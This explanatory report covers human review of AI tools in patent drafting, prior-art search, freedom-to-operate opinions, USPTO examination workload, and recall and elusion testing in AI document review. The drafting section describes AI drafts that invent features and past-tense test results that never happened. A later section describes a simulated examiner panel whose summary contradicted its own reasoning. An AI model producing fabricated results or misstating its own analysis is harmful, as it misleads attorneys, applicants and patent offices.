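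Examining each feature separately, rather than the whole claim at once, raised the largest model's F1 score for identifying new features from 44.7 to 59.7, but the accuracy of its novelty verdicts fell from 69.1% to 63.3%. The model found 81.8% of the new text, but only 53.5% of what it marked as new was new. It called only 30.2% of the claims novel, although about half were. A smaller model using the same procedure called 88.5% novel. These errors are a good reason for the attorney to check the rows and then apply the novelty rule herself, which takes a few seconds once the rows are right.

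The passages a tool cites also need checking. For individual features, the largest model found 39.1% of the passages the examiner had cited, and only 17.0% of the passages it chose were on the examiner's list. These figures somewhat understate the model's performance, since an examiner doesn't cite every relevant passage. Even when the smaller model was given the examiner's own passages, its verdicts hardly improved. The attorney's time is therefore best spent deciding whether a passage discloses the feature, even if the tool has found the right page.

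Error rates can help a reviewer decide which rows of a claim chart to read first. Suppose a tool judges each of five features correctly 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent. If the earlier document discloses all five features, any mistake produces a false "novel", which happens 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, of the time. If the document lacks exactly one feature, a false "not novel" requires a mistake on that feature and none on the other four, which happens about 4% of the time. So when a claim's novelty depends on one missing feature, the reviewer should search the whole document for it, including under other names. When the chart shows five matches, the reviewer can start with the feature the inventor believes is new.

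The models tested were open-weight, so a firm can run them on its own computers, and stronger models may do better. The tests also covered only one document at a time in a few technical fields, so they don't show how well a model would chart a chemical patent or combine two documents to assess inventive step.

### Support and invented results in the draft

The attorney should be able to find support in the description for every claim feature in a draft application. Suppose an AI-written claim specifies that the pitch sensor averages its readings over two seconds, and this detail appears nowhere else in the draft. If the inventor confirms it, the attorney can add it to the description before filing, but not afterwards, because applicants in both Europe and the US cannot add new technical content to a filed application.

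When the same model wrote both the claims and the description, the attorney has to trace each feature back to something from the inventor, such as a drawing, an email or meeting notes. Checking that the description supports the claims isn't enough, because both can include a sensor that the company never designed.

Test results in a draft patent application need human review. "In tests with 40 riders, the lamp reduced glare by 62%" looks like an ordinary sentence. If nobody ran the tests, the company could lose its patent over the false statement, and the attorney who files it would probably breach the certification in 37 CFR 11.18. The US patent office accepts predicted examples, but applicants should not describe them in the past tense as if they had happened. A reviewer can mark every result and past-tense experiment in the draft and ask the inventor for the supporting records.

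Software can help with the arithmetic. Kashani planted seven ratios that contradicted the numbers beside them, such as "700/50 = 3.0×", among seven correct ones. A fixed calculation, with no language model involved, caught all seven and raised no false alarms. Another fixed check rejected all eight circuit designs that Kashani had falsely presented as better than every earlier design, and accepted all eight that really were better. One of the false claims compared a design with an empty list of earlier designs. (An attorney should be equally suspicious of a search report that calls an invention novel because the search returned nothing.)

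With so few cases, the true catch rates could be as low as about 65%. A bigger limitation is that Kashani gave the checks the correct inputs. In a real draft, someone first has to find the right numbers to compare, and a calculation can't show whether 40 riders tested the lamp. Human reviewers should therefore focus on where each number came from.

European guidance sets a fairly demanding standard for checking. Forresters' *Overview of updates to the Guidelines for examination* reports that, since April 2025, the European Patent Office's guidelines have held the applicant and the attorney responsible for an application's content, whether or not AI helped to prepare it. Under epi's guidelines, the attorney's checks must make the work at least as good as a competent human practitioner's. The epi committee accepts that an attorney can do her job by checking others' work, but she must know the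 key features of the process, and the checking should never be "merely a trivial aspect" of the work.

Gray calls the effort of all this checking a "truth tax". A claim chart with paragraph numbers takes little effort to check, and she can verify it faster than she could write it. A 40-page AI description of an invention she hardly knows may take too much, because she would have to learn the invention anyway before checking the draft.

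### Who conceived the invention?

Drafting tools can add features to an invention as well as describe them. Suppose the company's founder thought of the first four features and the AI suggested the pitch sensor. The attorney then has to ask whether a human invented the claimed lamp.

The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) applies the same test to AI-assisted inventions as to all others. Only a natural person can be an inventor, and she must have conceived the invention, which means forming "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". A general goal or research plan is not enough; she has to know every limitation of the claim clearly enough that a person of ordinary skill could build the invention without extensive research.

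The guidance, published on 28 November 2025, replaced a version from February 2024. The earlier version used the Pannu factors, a three-part test for joint inventors named after a 1998 court decision, to assess a person's work with an AI system. The office now applies those factors only to decide which of several people who worked on an invention were inventors. It treats AI as a tool comparable to laboratory equipment, and an inventor may use ideas that the tool generates.

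This leaves the question of the pitch sensor partly open. The founder may take an idea from a tool, but she must still have conceived the claimed invention, and the guidance doesn't define the difference between conceiving a feature and approving one. Her position is stronger if she worked out how the sensor should control the beam, and weak if she first saw the feature in a finished claim and only approved it.

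An examiner will rarely investigate whether the named inventors are the real ones, because the office presumes that they are. A competitor trying to invalidate the patent has more reason to. Rich and Borella (2025) point out that the old and new guidance rest on the same court decisions, and that the new guidance shifts the emphasis towards granting patents. Courts don't have to adopt that emphasis, so an attorney should not treat the new guidance as permission to stop asking about inventorship.

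Morgan Lewis' *USPTO Issues Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) recommends documenting the human contribution. The best time to do this is before the inventor reads the AI draft. The attorney can ask the inventor to explain each feature in her own words and take dated notes. If a feature first appears in the AI draft, the attorney can record who developed it further or remove it from the claim.

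Companies that file abroad first also need to check whether the foreign application names an AI tool as the only inventor. If it does, the USPTO will not let a later US application claim priority from it. The company would then lose the benefit of the earlier filing date, and anything published between the two filings could count against the US application.

### The reply to the patent office

If an examiner rejects a five-feature claim and cites a headlamp as prior art, the attorney should check the examiner's claim chart before she looks at an AI-drafted reply. Examiners can also mistake one pitch sensor for another, whether or not they use AI.

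She then has to review the arguments and amendments in the draft. The right argument is that sensor 14 is a microphone. If the draft also includes the argument that the headlamp has no sensor for oncoming riders, she must remove it, because paragraph 15 describes one. Even a true argument can do harm if it isn't needed, because US courts may later hold the owner to a narrow reading used to get the patent. Changing "pitch sensor" to "gyroscope" might satisfy the examiner, but if the original application never mentioned a gyroscope, the amendment probably adds new content.

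A well-argued answer can make these mistakes easier to miss. Khera, Alamian and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Understand As Well As Apply Patent Regulations*, asked patent experts to assess AI models' answers to questions from the European qualifying examination. The experts valued clarity and legal reasoning more than correctness. The models are now old, but the experts' preference may well be the same.

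An attorney could also use AI to rehearse an examination, though the evidence so far is discouraging. Kashani gave 14 granted US patents to a simulated panel of examiners, and the system recorded rejections against all of them. The real examiners had cited none of the earlier documents that the panel proposed. Software faults caused some of the rejections. In one case, the panel's written analysis accepted all 25 claims as eligible for a patent, but the system's summary recorded them all as rejected. The system had also supplied "prior art" that dated from after the patent application.

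After repairs, the panel allowed 5 of 9 granted patents, and the average number of rejected claims per patent fell from 17.6 to 1.8. The improvement is large, but the samples differed, and because every patent had been granted, a panel that approved everything would have scored perfectly. An attorney using such a tool should compare its summary with the underlying reasoning and check the date of each cited document before answering.

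If the case goes to a video hearing at the European Patent Office, she should take her own notes. Mathys & Squire explain that the office may use AI to draft the minutes, and that it deletes the sound recording after sending them out.

### Freedom to operate

A lamp can be new and still infringe an older patent. The owner of the 2009 headlamp may have obtained patents in Japan and other countries, and these could last until 2029. Suppose one of them covers any vehicle lamp with a sensor for oncoming traffic and a controller that lowers the beam. The company's lamp has both, so selling it in that country would infringe. The pitch sensor made the company's own claim novel, but adding it doesn't prevent infringement, because the lamp still has the features that someone else has patented.

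A freedom-to-operate opinion advises whether a company can sell its product in particular countries without infringing someone else's patent. The claim chart compares each feature of another owner's patent claim with the product. A false match may lead the company to redesign the product unnecessarily or pay for a licence it doesn't need. Wrongly marking a feature "not present" is usually worse, because the company may build a factory and then face a court order to stop selling. The attorney should check most carefully the rows where the tool found a difference, and consider whether a court might treat the claimed feature and its counterpart in the product as equivalent.

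She also has to check what went into the chart:

- The claims should be the granted ones, in the version now in force. An AI tool that reads the published application may be comparing the lamp with claims that the owner narrowed years ago.
- The patent must be in force in a country where the company makes or sells the lamp. Owners often let patents lapse by not paying the fees.
- The product description should match what the factory will make. If the engineers replaced the light sensor with a camera last month, a chart based on the old design is out of date.

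A missed patent is again the hardest error to find in an infringement search. Unlike in a novelty search, expired patents no longer matter, and the attorney can search by owner, starting with the companies most likely to sue. She should also look for pending applications, whose claims may still change, and date the opinion. The tests by Knappich and colleagues and Wang and colleagues measured novelty, not infringement, so their figures don't show how reliable a tool would be at this work.

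Gray warns that in litigation a company may have to disclose AI "opinions" on its files, and that entering advice into a free tool can cause the client to lose legal privilege. An early chart that wrongly shows infringement could help an opponent argue that the company knew of the patent and went ahead anyway. An attorney who rejects a finding should keep her correction and reasons with the chart.

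## Patent examiners, AI tools and the time to check

When the application for the bicycle lamp reaches the US patent office, an examiner searches for earlier documents, compares them with the claims, and writes back to allow or reject each claim. AI tools already help him search, and the office plans to test whether they can also help him compare. He still makes the decision, but how well he can check a tool's work depends on how much time he has.

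### What the US tools do

The U.S. Patent and Trademark Office has used AI to classify patent applications since 2021. In 2022 it added Similarity Search, which compares the text of an application with earlier patent documents and returns a ranked list. The office's director, Squires (2026), states in *Oversight of the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office* that its AI search tools became mandatory for every patent application in July 2025. Examiners must run the tools, but they decide which documents to open, whether to search further, and what each document discloses.

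Patent examiners have good reason to search further in mechanical fields. *AI Use at the USPTO*, a newsletter from the law firm OBWB, points out that Similarity Search uses only text and ignores drawings. An old patent that shows a bracket's shape in a drawing but barely describes it could therefore rank low, however close it is to the invention.

In October 2025 the office also began sending some applicants the results of an AI search before an examiner had looked at their applications. Under the Artificial Intelligence Search Automated Pilot Program, or ASAP!, a tool searched US and foreign patent documents and sent each applicant up to ten, ranked by relevance. Applicants didn't have to reply, but if the list included something close to their invention, they could amend their claims, ask for a delay, or abandon the application and get some of their fees back.

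The USPTO's *Artificial Intelligence Search Automated Pilot Program* explains that examiners treat the ten documents listed in the AI search notice like any others in the office's search files. An examiner doesn't have to list one on the record unless they rely on it to reject a claim. The notice stays in the application's file, but a later reader can't tell from it how many of the documents the examiner opened.

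Few applicants took part. The office had room for 3,200 applications, but by 16 April 2026 it had received 169 petitions and granted 76, according to IPWatchdog's *USPTO Pushes for More ASAP! Search Pilot Participants with Extended Deadline* (2026). It had already waived the petition fee and then extended the deadline to 1 June. The programme has since closed, and OBWB notes that little information about it has come out.

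In an anonymous comment on IPWatchdog's article, one patent attorney who took part complained that three of the ten documents were barely relevant and the other seven "missed the mark by miles". This is one person's view of one search. Data on how useful the lists were to applicants would be a much better basis for judging the tool, and the office said it might collect such data.

SCOUT is a chatbot for the office's staff, who can choose among language models from several companies. The office loaded its examining manual into SCOUT so that new examiners could ask about procedure "without having to bother their supervisory patent examiner", as the office's former chief information officer put it in a report by MeriTalk, a government technology news site. This saves supervisors time, but a supervisor who hears a question is more likely than a chatbot to notice that the examiner has misunderstood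 the application.

As of April 2026, patent examiners could not use generative AI for official examination, according to Snell & Wilmer's *Inside the USPTO's AI Rollout* (2026), a law firm's account of a USPTO webinar. Some supervisors had been testing an approved tool since the previous summer. The office planned small pilots over the next year in which a tool would outline what the claims mean, summarise inventions and match claims to passages in earlier documents. Examiners would remain the authors and final decision-makers, and every AI suggestion would have to be traceable to a source.

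The office promised not to expand these pilots without clear evidence of better quality. It mentioned measuring time saved, the clarity of examiners' first letters, the number of later rounds of argument, and examiners' satisfaction. An examiner who missed the 2009 headlamp could score well on all four. A better test would be to include some applications for which the office already knows the most damaging document, and count how often examiners find it with and without the tool.

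By October 2026 the USPTO was discussing AI agents for examiners. Barry Schindler, the acting commissioner for patents, said a review with agents might take only a year, since people could "pick up the phone and have conversations" (Graham, 2026, *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads*). In February an application took an average of 27.9 months from start to finish. If Schindler meant conversations with applicants, examiners would also need time for them, but in October 2025 the office had limited the interviews it pays examiners for.

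### Why a class is easier to check than a search

The trademark side of the office has moved faster. Its Class ACT tool assigns new applications to international classes of goods and services, and adds codes that describe any logo. It also supplies "pseudo marks", which are ordinary spellings of unusual names, so that a search for "quick light" can find "Kwik Lite". This work used to take staff about five months, and the USPTO says it now takes minutes or even seconds. By July 2026 Class ACT had analysed 250,000 applications, according to the USPTO's *Head of the class*, and all trademark examining attorneys had access to SCOUT.

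IPWatchdog attributes the different receptions of Class ACT and ASAP! to the tasks they perform. Classification has clear inputs and answers that people can verify, while a prior art search requires judgement about the technology and the scope of the claims.

Suppose the lamp company applies to register its brand name, and the tool puts the application in class 12, which covers vehicles. A reviewer can correct this from a single page by reading the words "bicycle lamps", checking the list of 45 classes, and moving the application to class 11, which covers lighting. An examiner with a list of ten patents can also reject the irrelevant ones quickly, but he has to search again to find out which relevant patents are missing.

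The tasks do differ, but the low number of petitions for ASAP! is weak evidence of that. Class ACT processes applications without any action by the applicant. To join ASAP!, an applicant had to file a petition on the same day as the application and, for the first five months, pay $450. The paperwork may have deterred some attorneys.

Even output that is easy to check may not be checked in time. According to IPWatchdog, people review Class ACT's output before it takes effect. According to the USPTO's own announcement, staff still review the information, but examining attorneys and the public can use it almost instantly. If so, someone could search for similar brands using a code that nobody has reviewed, and the reviewer would be monitoring output already in use ("on the loop") rather than approving it first ("in the loop").

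A wrong class can also cause a wrong search. The ASAP! tool used each application's technical class to decide what to look for, so a lamp filed under the wrong technology could have produced ten documents about something else. An office that can afford only a brief human check before the search should probably spend it on the class. (Corrections to classes are also convenient for retraining a model, because the right answer comes from a fixed list.)

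### The throughput constraint

In fiscal year 2024, the US office's 8,944 examiners evaluated about 527,000 applications, according to Patent Progress' *GAO Report Confirms Systemic Patent Quality Issues at USPTO* (2025). That is 59 each, or more than one a week. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, expresses the condition for reviewing work like this properly as

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*

where *V* is the number of items to review in a period, *L* is the time each one needs for a review of the required depth, and *C* is the reviewers' available time. For example, an examiner with 1,500 hours a year and 60 applications that need 25 hours each has just enough time.

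If he receives 75 applications instead, he needs 1,875 hours but has only 80% of that time. He can leave 15 applications for next year, which adds to the backlog, or spend 20 hours on each of the 75, which means he searches less and his catch rate falls.

The patent office may not notice that an examiner's catch rate has fallen. Suppose that one application in five has a serious flaw that is hard to find, and that he catches 75% of these flaws with 25 hours per application but 60% with 20 hours. At 25 hours each, he reviews 60 applications, 12 of them flawed, and he catches 9 flaws and misses 3. At 20 hours each, he reviews 75 applications, 15 of them flawed, and he catches 9 flaws and misses 6. He now misses twice as many flaws, but his record still shows 9 good rejections. The formula for escaped errors still applies, but the catch rate now depends on the workload.

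### What doubling capacity buys

Naito's main result is that if the total load, *V* × *L*, grows by a constant percentage each year and capacity grows by a constant number of hours, the load eventually exceeds the capacity, however large the initial margin. At 30% growth, the load doubles in about 2.6 years, because 1.3 to the power of 2.6 is roughly 2. Doubling the number of examiners would therefore delay the shortfall by only 2.6 years if the office hired nobody after that. Permanently removing 95% of the load would delay it by 11.4 years.

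Slowing the growth has a larger effect. Cutting growth from 30% to 15% would nearly double the time before the load exceeded a fixed capacity, and if growth stopped, an office that could handle its current load would remain able to do so. Naito concludes that hiring and better tools can only delay the problem unless capacity grows at the same percentage rate as the load.

The mathematics is simple and correct, but Naito calls the constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis. The 30% is an example, not an estimate for any patent office. According to Squires, the US office received about 475,000 new applications in fiscal year 2025, only 2% more than the year before. At 2% annual growth, doubled capacity would be enough for 35 years, as long as each application took no longer to examine. AI could change that by making long applications easy to write, but Naito acknowledges that the growth of *L* is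 uncertain.

The model is therefore a poor guide to when the US office will run out of time. It is more useful as a warning that a change in the growth rate could quickly overwhelm an office that plans based on past filings.

### Japan's filing surge

Such a change may have started in Japan. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as in November. Naito reports that the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. One month is too short to establish a growth rate, and a press report doesn't show how many of the applications came from AI tools or how many applicants filed them. Still, filings can jump by more than 50,000 in a month, and no office could hire examiners fast enough to keep up.

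Japan's procedure gives its examiners some protection from a surge of speculative applications. An applicant must request examination separately, within three years of filing, and pay a fee that depends partly on the number of claims. Anyone who used AI to file a thousand such applications would have to decide which were worth the fee. In the US, an applicant pays for examination when filing, and the application joins the queue without a further request. More of a similar surge would therefore join the US queue, and sooner, although the higher cost of filing might discourage some applications.

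### Evidence that time affects quality

The best evidence that examiners' time matters comes from a 2017 study by Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman. The US patent office gives examiners fewer hours per application as they are promoted, because it expects experience to make them faster. According to Naito's summary, examiners searched less and granted more patents after these promotions, and those patents were less likely to be valid on average. These results are striking because more experience should have made examiners better at finding prior art.

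The study predates today's tools, and a good AI search might let an examiner do in 20 hours what once took 25. But given the finding, an office that wants to cut the hours first and expects the tool to make up for the lost time should have to show that it will.

Pressure at the European Patent Office shows up partly as delay. Naito cites a study of more than 200,000 European applications, which found that examination took longer when an application had more claims or when the office had a heavier workload at the time of filing. Those durations include waiting, so they don't measure how many hours examiners spent. Still, applicants can complain about a delay, which is easier to notice than a shortened search.

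US patent examiners have complained for years about having too little time. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Intellectual Property* (2025) that examiners said they lacked the time, training and resources to review applications thoroughly, especially for complicated new technology. GAO held focus groups with nearly 50 examiners, fewer than 1% of the total, so we don't know how widely their colleagues shared this view.

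The patent office replied that its own data showed no problem and that examiners had enough time, according to MLex's *USPTO responds to GAO report, says pendency comes with trade-offs* (2025). It added that a trade-off between time and quality was necessary to keep waiting times down. These answers are hard to reconcile, because if examiners had enough time, working faster wouldn't reduce quality.

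The office has since required examiners to meet 100% of their production goals, up from 95%, with no corresponding change in pay, according to JD Supra's *2025 USPTO Recap* (2025). An examiner who was just meeting the old requirement now has 5% less time for each application.

### The 2026 audit

In November 2026 the GAO published a second report, *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office*, on the effects of this push. The backlog of unexamined applications had fallen from about 838,000 in January 2025 to about 756,000 in August 2026. The office did this by requiring examiners to review more applications, cutting their training and expanding the use of AI search tools.

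That reduction is smaller than the office had planned. In March, Squires told Congress that the backlog would be about 688,000 by the end of the fiscal year in September. The office's longer-term goal is fewer than 599,000, and the GAO found that the office is unlikely to reach that goal before 2031 unless fewer examiners leave. The share of examiners who leave each year rose from 2.9% in fiscal year 2020 to 7.6% in 2025 and was still 7.6% in August 2026.

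Applicants were also waiting 11% longer for a final decision than in January 2025. Part of the increase was deliberate. Squires explained that the office had assigned its examiners the oldest applications first, which raises the average wait for completed cases. The increase therefore doesn't prove that the office is falling further behind, and it should reverse once the oldest cases are gone.

The GAO based its warning about quality on interviews with examiners, their union, former officials and others, who said that the heavier workload and reduced training could make examination worse and lead more people to leave. The union has an interest in lighter workloads, and these opinions are weaker evidence than a count of invalid patents would be, but the warning is consistent with what Frakes and Wasserman found. The cut in training is especially worrying when examiners are also getting new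 AI tools, because a new examiner who hasn't learned to search well by hand will find it harder to notice when a tool has searched badly.

Delay also hurts companies and inventors. The USPTO cites its own studies, in which shortening the wait by one week raised a US company's value by about $35,000 on average. If the office doubled examiners' hours per application without adding staff, many inventors would be left without a patent while competitors copied their inventions. To improve quality without adding delay, the office has to increase *C*, reduce *L* without losing depth, or reduce *V*.

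### More staff

The obvious way to increase *C* is to hire more examiners. The office planned to hire about 900 in fiscal year 2026 and 1,100 the next year (Robertson, 2026, *USPTO rolls out advanced AI tools as hiring ramps back up*). With roughly 8,900 examiners and 7.6% leaving each year, about 680 of the first 900 would only replace departures. The net gain would be about 220 examiners, or 2.5%, slightly more than the recent growth in filings.

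If attrition returned to its 2020 level, only about 260 examiners would leave each year. The office would keep another 420 examiners, nearly half as many as it planned to hire. They would already know the job, whereas new examiners take up supervisors' time while they learn. Retaining examiners is therefore probably the most efficient way to add review time, but the office's higher production goals may be making it harder.

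### AI assistance

A search tool saves time only if the examiner can skip some of the work he did before. Reading ten suggested documents at 15 minutes each takes two and a half hours, a tenth of the 25-hour allowance in the example. If the suggestions are good enough to replace five hours of his own searching, he saves two and a half hours. If he still has to do his usual search, the reading adds two and a half hours to his work.

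Squires reports that examiners now put foreign prior art on the record more often. This is encouraging, but a document on the record isn't necessarily relevant. OBWB has the impression that examiners increasingly combine five or more documents to reject a claim as obvious, and suspects that some rely too heavily on Similarity Search's ranked lists. The firm calls its evidence anecdotal. Experiments on how patent searchers use AI advice provide better evidence about the risk of relying too heavily on it.

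A tool can also help only so much while a person has to make the decision. If 5 of the 25 hours go on judgements that the examiner must make himself, a perfect tool for everything else could increase his output at most fivefold. If filings grow by 30% a year, that increase would keep up with them for about six years. At 2% growth it would keep up for decades, so AI assistance could be enough for an office whose filings grow slowly. Naito treats the effect of AI assistance as a one-off gain. That may be too pessimistic while the tools are improving every year, but the examiner will still have to spend the five hours unless the law lets him delegate those judgements.

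### Second reviewers

An office can also have a second person check the examiner's work. JD Supra reports that US supervisors now have to review every letter in which an examiner accepts or rejects claims, including letters by experienced examiners. But supervisors have limited time too. If a supervisor receives 30 letters a week and can spend 15 minutes on each, she has time to check whether the reasoning makes sense and whether the cited passage supports it, but not to repeat the search, so she won't find the headlamp that the examiner missed.

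In October 2025 the office began a pilot that added another layer of review for some of its most senior examiners. Squires suspended it in May 2026 in response to supervisors' feedback, according to Bloomberg Law's *Patent Office Boss Scraps ‘Unacceptable’ Examination Initiative* (2026), which describes declining morale at the office. Reviewing the most experienced examiners' work is a questionable use of scarce time unless there is evidence that they make more mistakes or more serious ones.

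In Europe, a division of three examiners decides whether to grant a patent, but one of them normally does most of the work beforehand. The other two can formally object, but they will add little if they read only the first examiner's conclusions. An office with limited hours would do better to have a second examiner search a small random sample of applications from scratch. That would catch few errors directly, but it would show where examiners need more time.

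### Limits and prices

The remaining option is to reduce what comes in. Patent offices already charge more for applications that take longer to examine, as Naito describes:

| Office | Extra charges |
|---|---|
| European Patent Office | Each claim after the 15th and each page after the 35th |
| US patent office | Claims after the 20th, independent claims after the third, and applications of more than 100 sheets |
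| Japan Patent Office | A charge per claim in the fee for requesting examination |

Applicants respond to these fees, but not always in ways that make the examiner's job easier. After the European office introduced its fees for extra claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. Descriptions have grown longer for two decades at offices that charge for claims but very little for length. Language models make such adjustments even easier, since they can compress a description to fit a page limit in seconds.

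In 2007 the US patent office adopted a rule that allowed applicants 5 independent claims and 25 claims in total as of right. Opponents challenged the rule in court, and the office withdrew it in 2009.

Naito proposes a system that would be harder to avoid. The office would score each application on several countable features, such as claims, pages and cited documents, and cap the hours examiners spend on review in each period. An applicant who exceeded her allowance could still file, but a person with a verified identity would have to spend time waiting for each extra application. Naito prefers waiting to fees because a rich company can easily pay a fee that would stop a small one.

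In simulations with assumed values, this system delayed overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening review alone. The advantage disappeared in most runs if applicants learned to get around the rules within about six years. The cap would protect the depth of each review, but if too many applications still came in, the backlog would grow without limit. Waiting also wastes people's time without raising any money, whereas a fee can pay for another examiner. A large company could also simply hire people to wait.

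The better first step seems to be fees that rise with the number and size of an applicant's filings, with discounts for small companies. In the US, these would also help with staffing, because the patent office is funded entirely by fees. David Kappos, a former director, described in *Renewal of USPTO Fee Setting Authority* (2026) how the office had to freeze hiring and suspend training when its income fell in 2009. By May 2010, it had lost 127 examiners that fiscal year and replaced nine.

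The drawback is that fees are slow to change. Kappos told Congress that changing a US patent fee generally takes about two years, including a committee review, a public hearing and a period in which Congress can block the change. At 30% annual growth, the load would rise by 69% over those two years. An office that wants to use fees against a surge like Japan's therefore has to get them approved in advance, perhaps as a higher rate that applies only once filings pass a set level.

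## Measuring what gets past reviewers

The US patent office's planned metrics for its AI pilots don't include the prior art that examiners miss. For more than a decade, litigation lawyers have estimated how many relevant documents they miss. In a US lawsuit, each side must hand over relevant documents that the other side requests. A large company may have millions of emails, so its lawyers use software to decide which ones to open. The other side wants to know how many relevant emails this process missed.

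Lawyers are poor judges of how many relevant documents they have missed unless they measure it. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues) describes a 1985 experiment in which experienced lawyers believed their keyword searches had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, when they had found about 20%.

### Continuous active learning

Lawyers call the use of ranking software technology-assisted review. A New York federal judge first approved it in 2012, according to Toal, Chepiga and Gotler (2026), in *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles*. A common version is continuous active learning, which Gordon Cormack and Maura Grossman developed. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) sets out the cycle:

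1. A lawyer gives the software an example of a relevant document, or a description of the topic, and an example of an irrelevant one.
2. A model learns from these examples and ranks all the other documents.
3. Lawyers open the highest-ranked batch and label each document as relevant or irrelevant.
4. The model learns from the new labels and ranks the remaining documents again.
5. The lawyers repeat steps 3 and 4 until they meet a stopping rule, for example when new batches contain hardly any relevant documents.

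In *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review*, Cormack and Grossman (2015) removed the settings that users had to tune for each case, so a short query is enough to start. Every label then affects what the lawyers see next. If a lawyer marks a relevant email as irrelevant, the model may push similar emails down the list, where nobody will open them.

### Recall, precision and the elusion test

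Recall is the share of all relevant documents that a review found. Precision is the share of the documents marked relevant that are actually relevant. If a company hands over 12,000 documents and 9,600 are relevant, precision is 80%. Recall is harder to calculate because nobody knows how many relevant documents the company had.

An elusion test estimates the number missed by sampling the discarded documents. Suppose the company discarded 100,000 documents. A lawyer reads a random sample of 1,500 and finds 6 relevant ones. The elusion rate is 6 ÷ 1,500, or 0.4%, so about 400 of the discarded documents are probably relevant. Estimated recall is

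9,600 ÷ (9,600 + 400) = 96%

Another sample could easily have contained 3 relevant documents, or 10. The 95% range for the number missed is about 150 to 870, which puts recall between roughly 92% and 98%.

A low elusion rate doesn't guarantee high recall. If the company had discarded a million documents with the same elusion rate, it would have missed about 4,000 relevant ones, and recall would be 71%. Measuring recall also takes a lot of reading when relevant documents are rare. Ahmadia and colleagues explain that estimating recall to within five percentage points takes a sample with about 385 relevant documents. If only 2% of the collection is relevant, someone has to read about 19,000 documents to find that many.

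### The documents that people reject

A review that uses active learning can miss a relevant document in two ways. The software may rank it so low that nobody opens it, or a lawyer may open it and mark it irrelevant. Many elusion tests sample only the unopened documents. Suppose the lawyers in the example also opened and rejected 20,000 documents, and 5% of those were relevant. The company would then have missed another 1,000, and its recall would be 87% instead of 96%.

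The difference can be much larger. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* cites a 2024 comparison, co-written by Grossman and Cormack, that found five instances of elusion tests overstating recall by 16 to 36 percentage points. One test estimated recall at 94%, while a fuller sample estimated it at 65%. The article's author advises plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter tests, but a law firm that has defended the use of AI in review reported a similar gap.

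In June 2026, Robert Keeling and colleagues at the firm Redgrave published a study of 45,004 documents from the opioid industry. Twenty-four people spent 1,123 hours reviewing them with active learning software. The elusion test found no relevant documents among the discards, which implied 100% recall. But Cameron reports in *Gen AI TAR* that when an expert read a random sample of the whole collection, estimated recall was 64%.

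### What courts have required

A 2018 order in an antitrust case about chicken prices is still the usual model for a fuller test. Under the order, by Gilbert (2018), in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, a lawyer who knows the case reads 3,000 documents without knowing how anyone classified them. The sample contains 500 documents marked relevant, 500 that a person rejected and 2,000 that nobody opened. The company uses the results to estimate the number of relevant documents in each group:

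recall = found ÷ (found + wrongly rejected + unopened)

Recall in the example is 9,600 ÷ (9,600 + 1,000 + 400), or 87%. The order describes recall of 70 to 80% as consistent with an adequate review but doesn't make that range a pass mark. Under the order, the content of the missed documents also matters, since 400 copies of a newsletter are less important than one email admitting to the scheme. The same test applies when people read everything without software, although the sample is divided differently.

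Courts still use this method. In a 2025 case about insulin prices, Express Scripts wanted its test to exclude documents that had been through quality control. The judge ordered it to sample the full collection, according to eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* (2025). She accepted a recall target of 70% or higher and declined to set a stopping point in advance.

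Recall also depends on which documents the test covers. If a keyword search keeps half of the relevant documents and the later review finds 70% of those, the company has found only 35% of all the relevant documents. According to the law firm Sidley, a judge in *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024) ordered the side producing documents to disclose "end-to-end recall", which covers the whole collection.

An opponent can't always get these figures. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, LinkedIn used a language model to make the final decisions on relevance, while people checked samples from each category. The plaintiffs asked for LinkedIn's elusion estimates, but in June 2026 the court refused because they hadn't identified a specific deficiency in what LinkedIn had handed over, according to *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026). Requiring a specific deficiency saves the parties from arguing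 about every review, but the standard is hard to meet because an elusion estimate is one of the best ways to find a deficiency. Two days later, another judge in the same district ordered Uber to give the Federal Trade Commission a random sample of training documents that Uber's reviewers had marked irrelevant.

### When a language model makes the decision

A language model can classify documents from written instructions, without training on thousands of labelled documents. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend testing it before and after the full review. Three of them work for Relativity, which sells such a tool. In their procedure, lawyers refine the instructions on a small set of documents, then run the model on a new random sample of about 1,000 that qualified reviewers have labelled. If the results meet targets set in advance, they run the model on the whole collection and take another sample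 at the end. A change to the model or the instructions may require a new test.

In July 2026 the parties to *James v. Cerebras*, a copyright case, agreed to a particularly detailed protocol. They must sample the documents the AI excludes, at 95% confidence with a margin of two percentage points, and they expect an elusion rate of no more than 3% (eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026)). They must also show each other their prompts. According to Twigger's *The First Stipulated ESI Protocol For Generative AI Review*, they must also report recall and precision, and discuss corrective measures if elusion exceeds 3%.

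Whether the 3% limit is as demanding as Twigger considers it depends on the collection. If 9,600 relevant documents were found and 100,000 documents discarded, the limit would allow 3,000 relevant documents to be missed, for a recall of 76%. If a million were discarded, it would allow 30,000 to be missed, for a recall of 24%. The duty to report recall is therefore the more useful protection.

Early results for language models are good. *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, by Keeling, Mangum and colleagues, reports 89% recall and 85% precision against human reviewers' decisions in a test on 1,600 documents from a real matter. In the Redgrave study, a language model reached 88% recall with 18 hours of one lawyer's time, compared with 64% for the team of 24.

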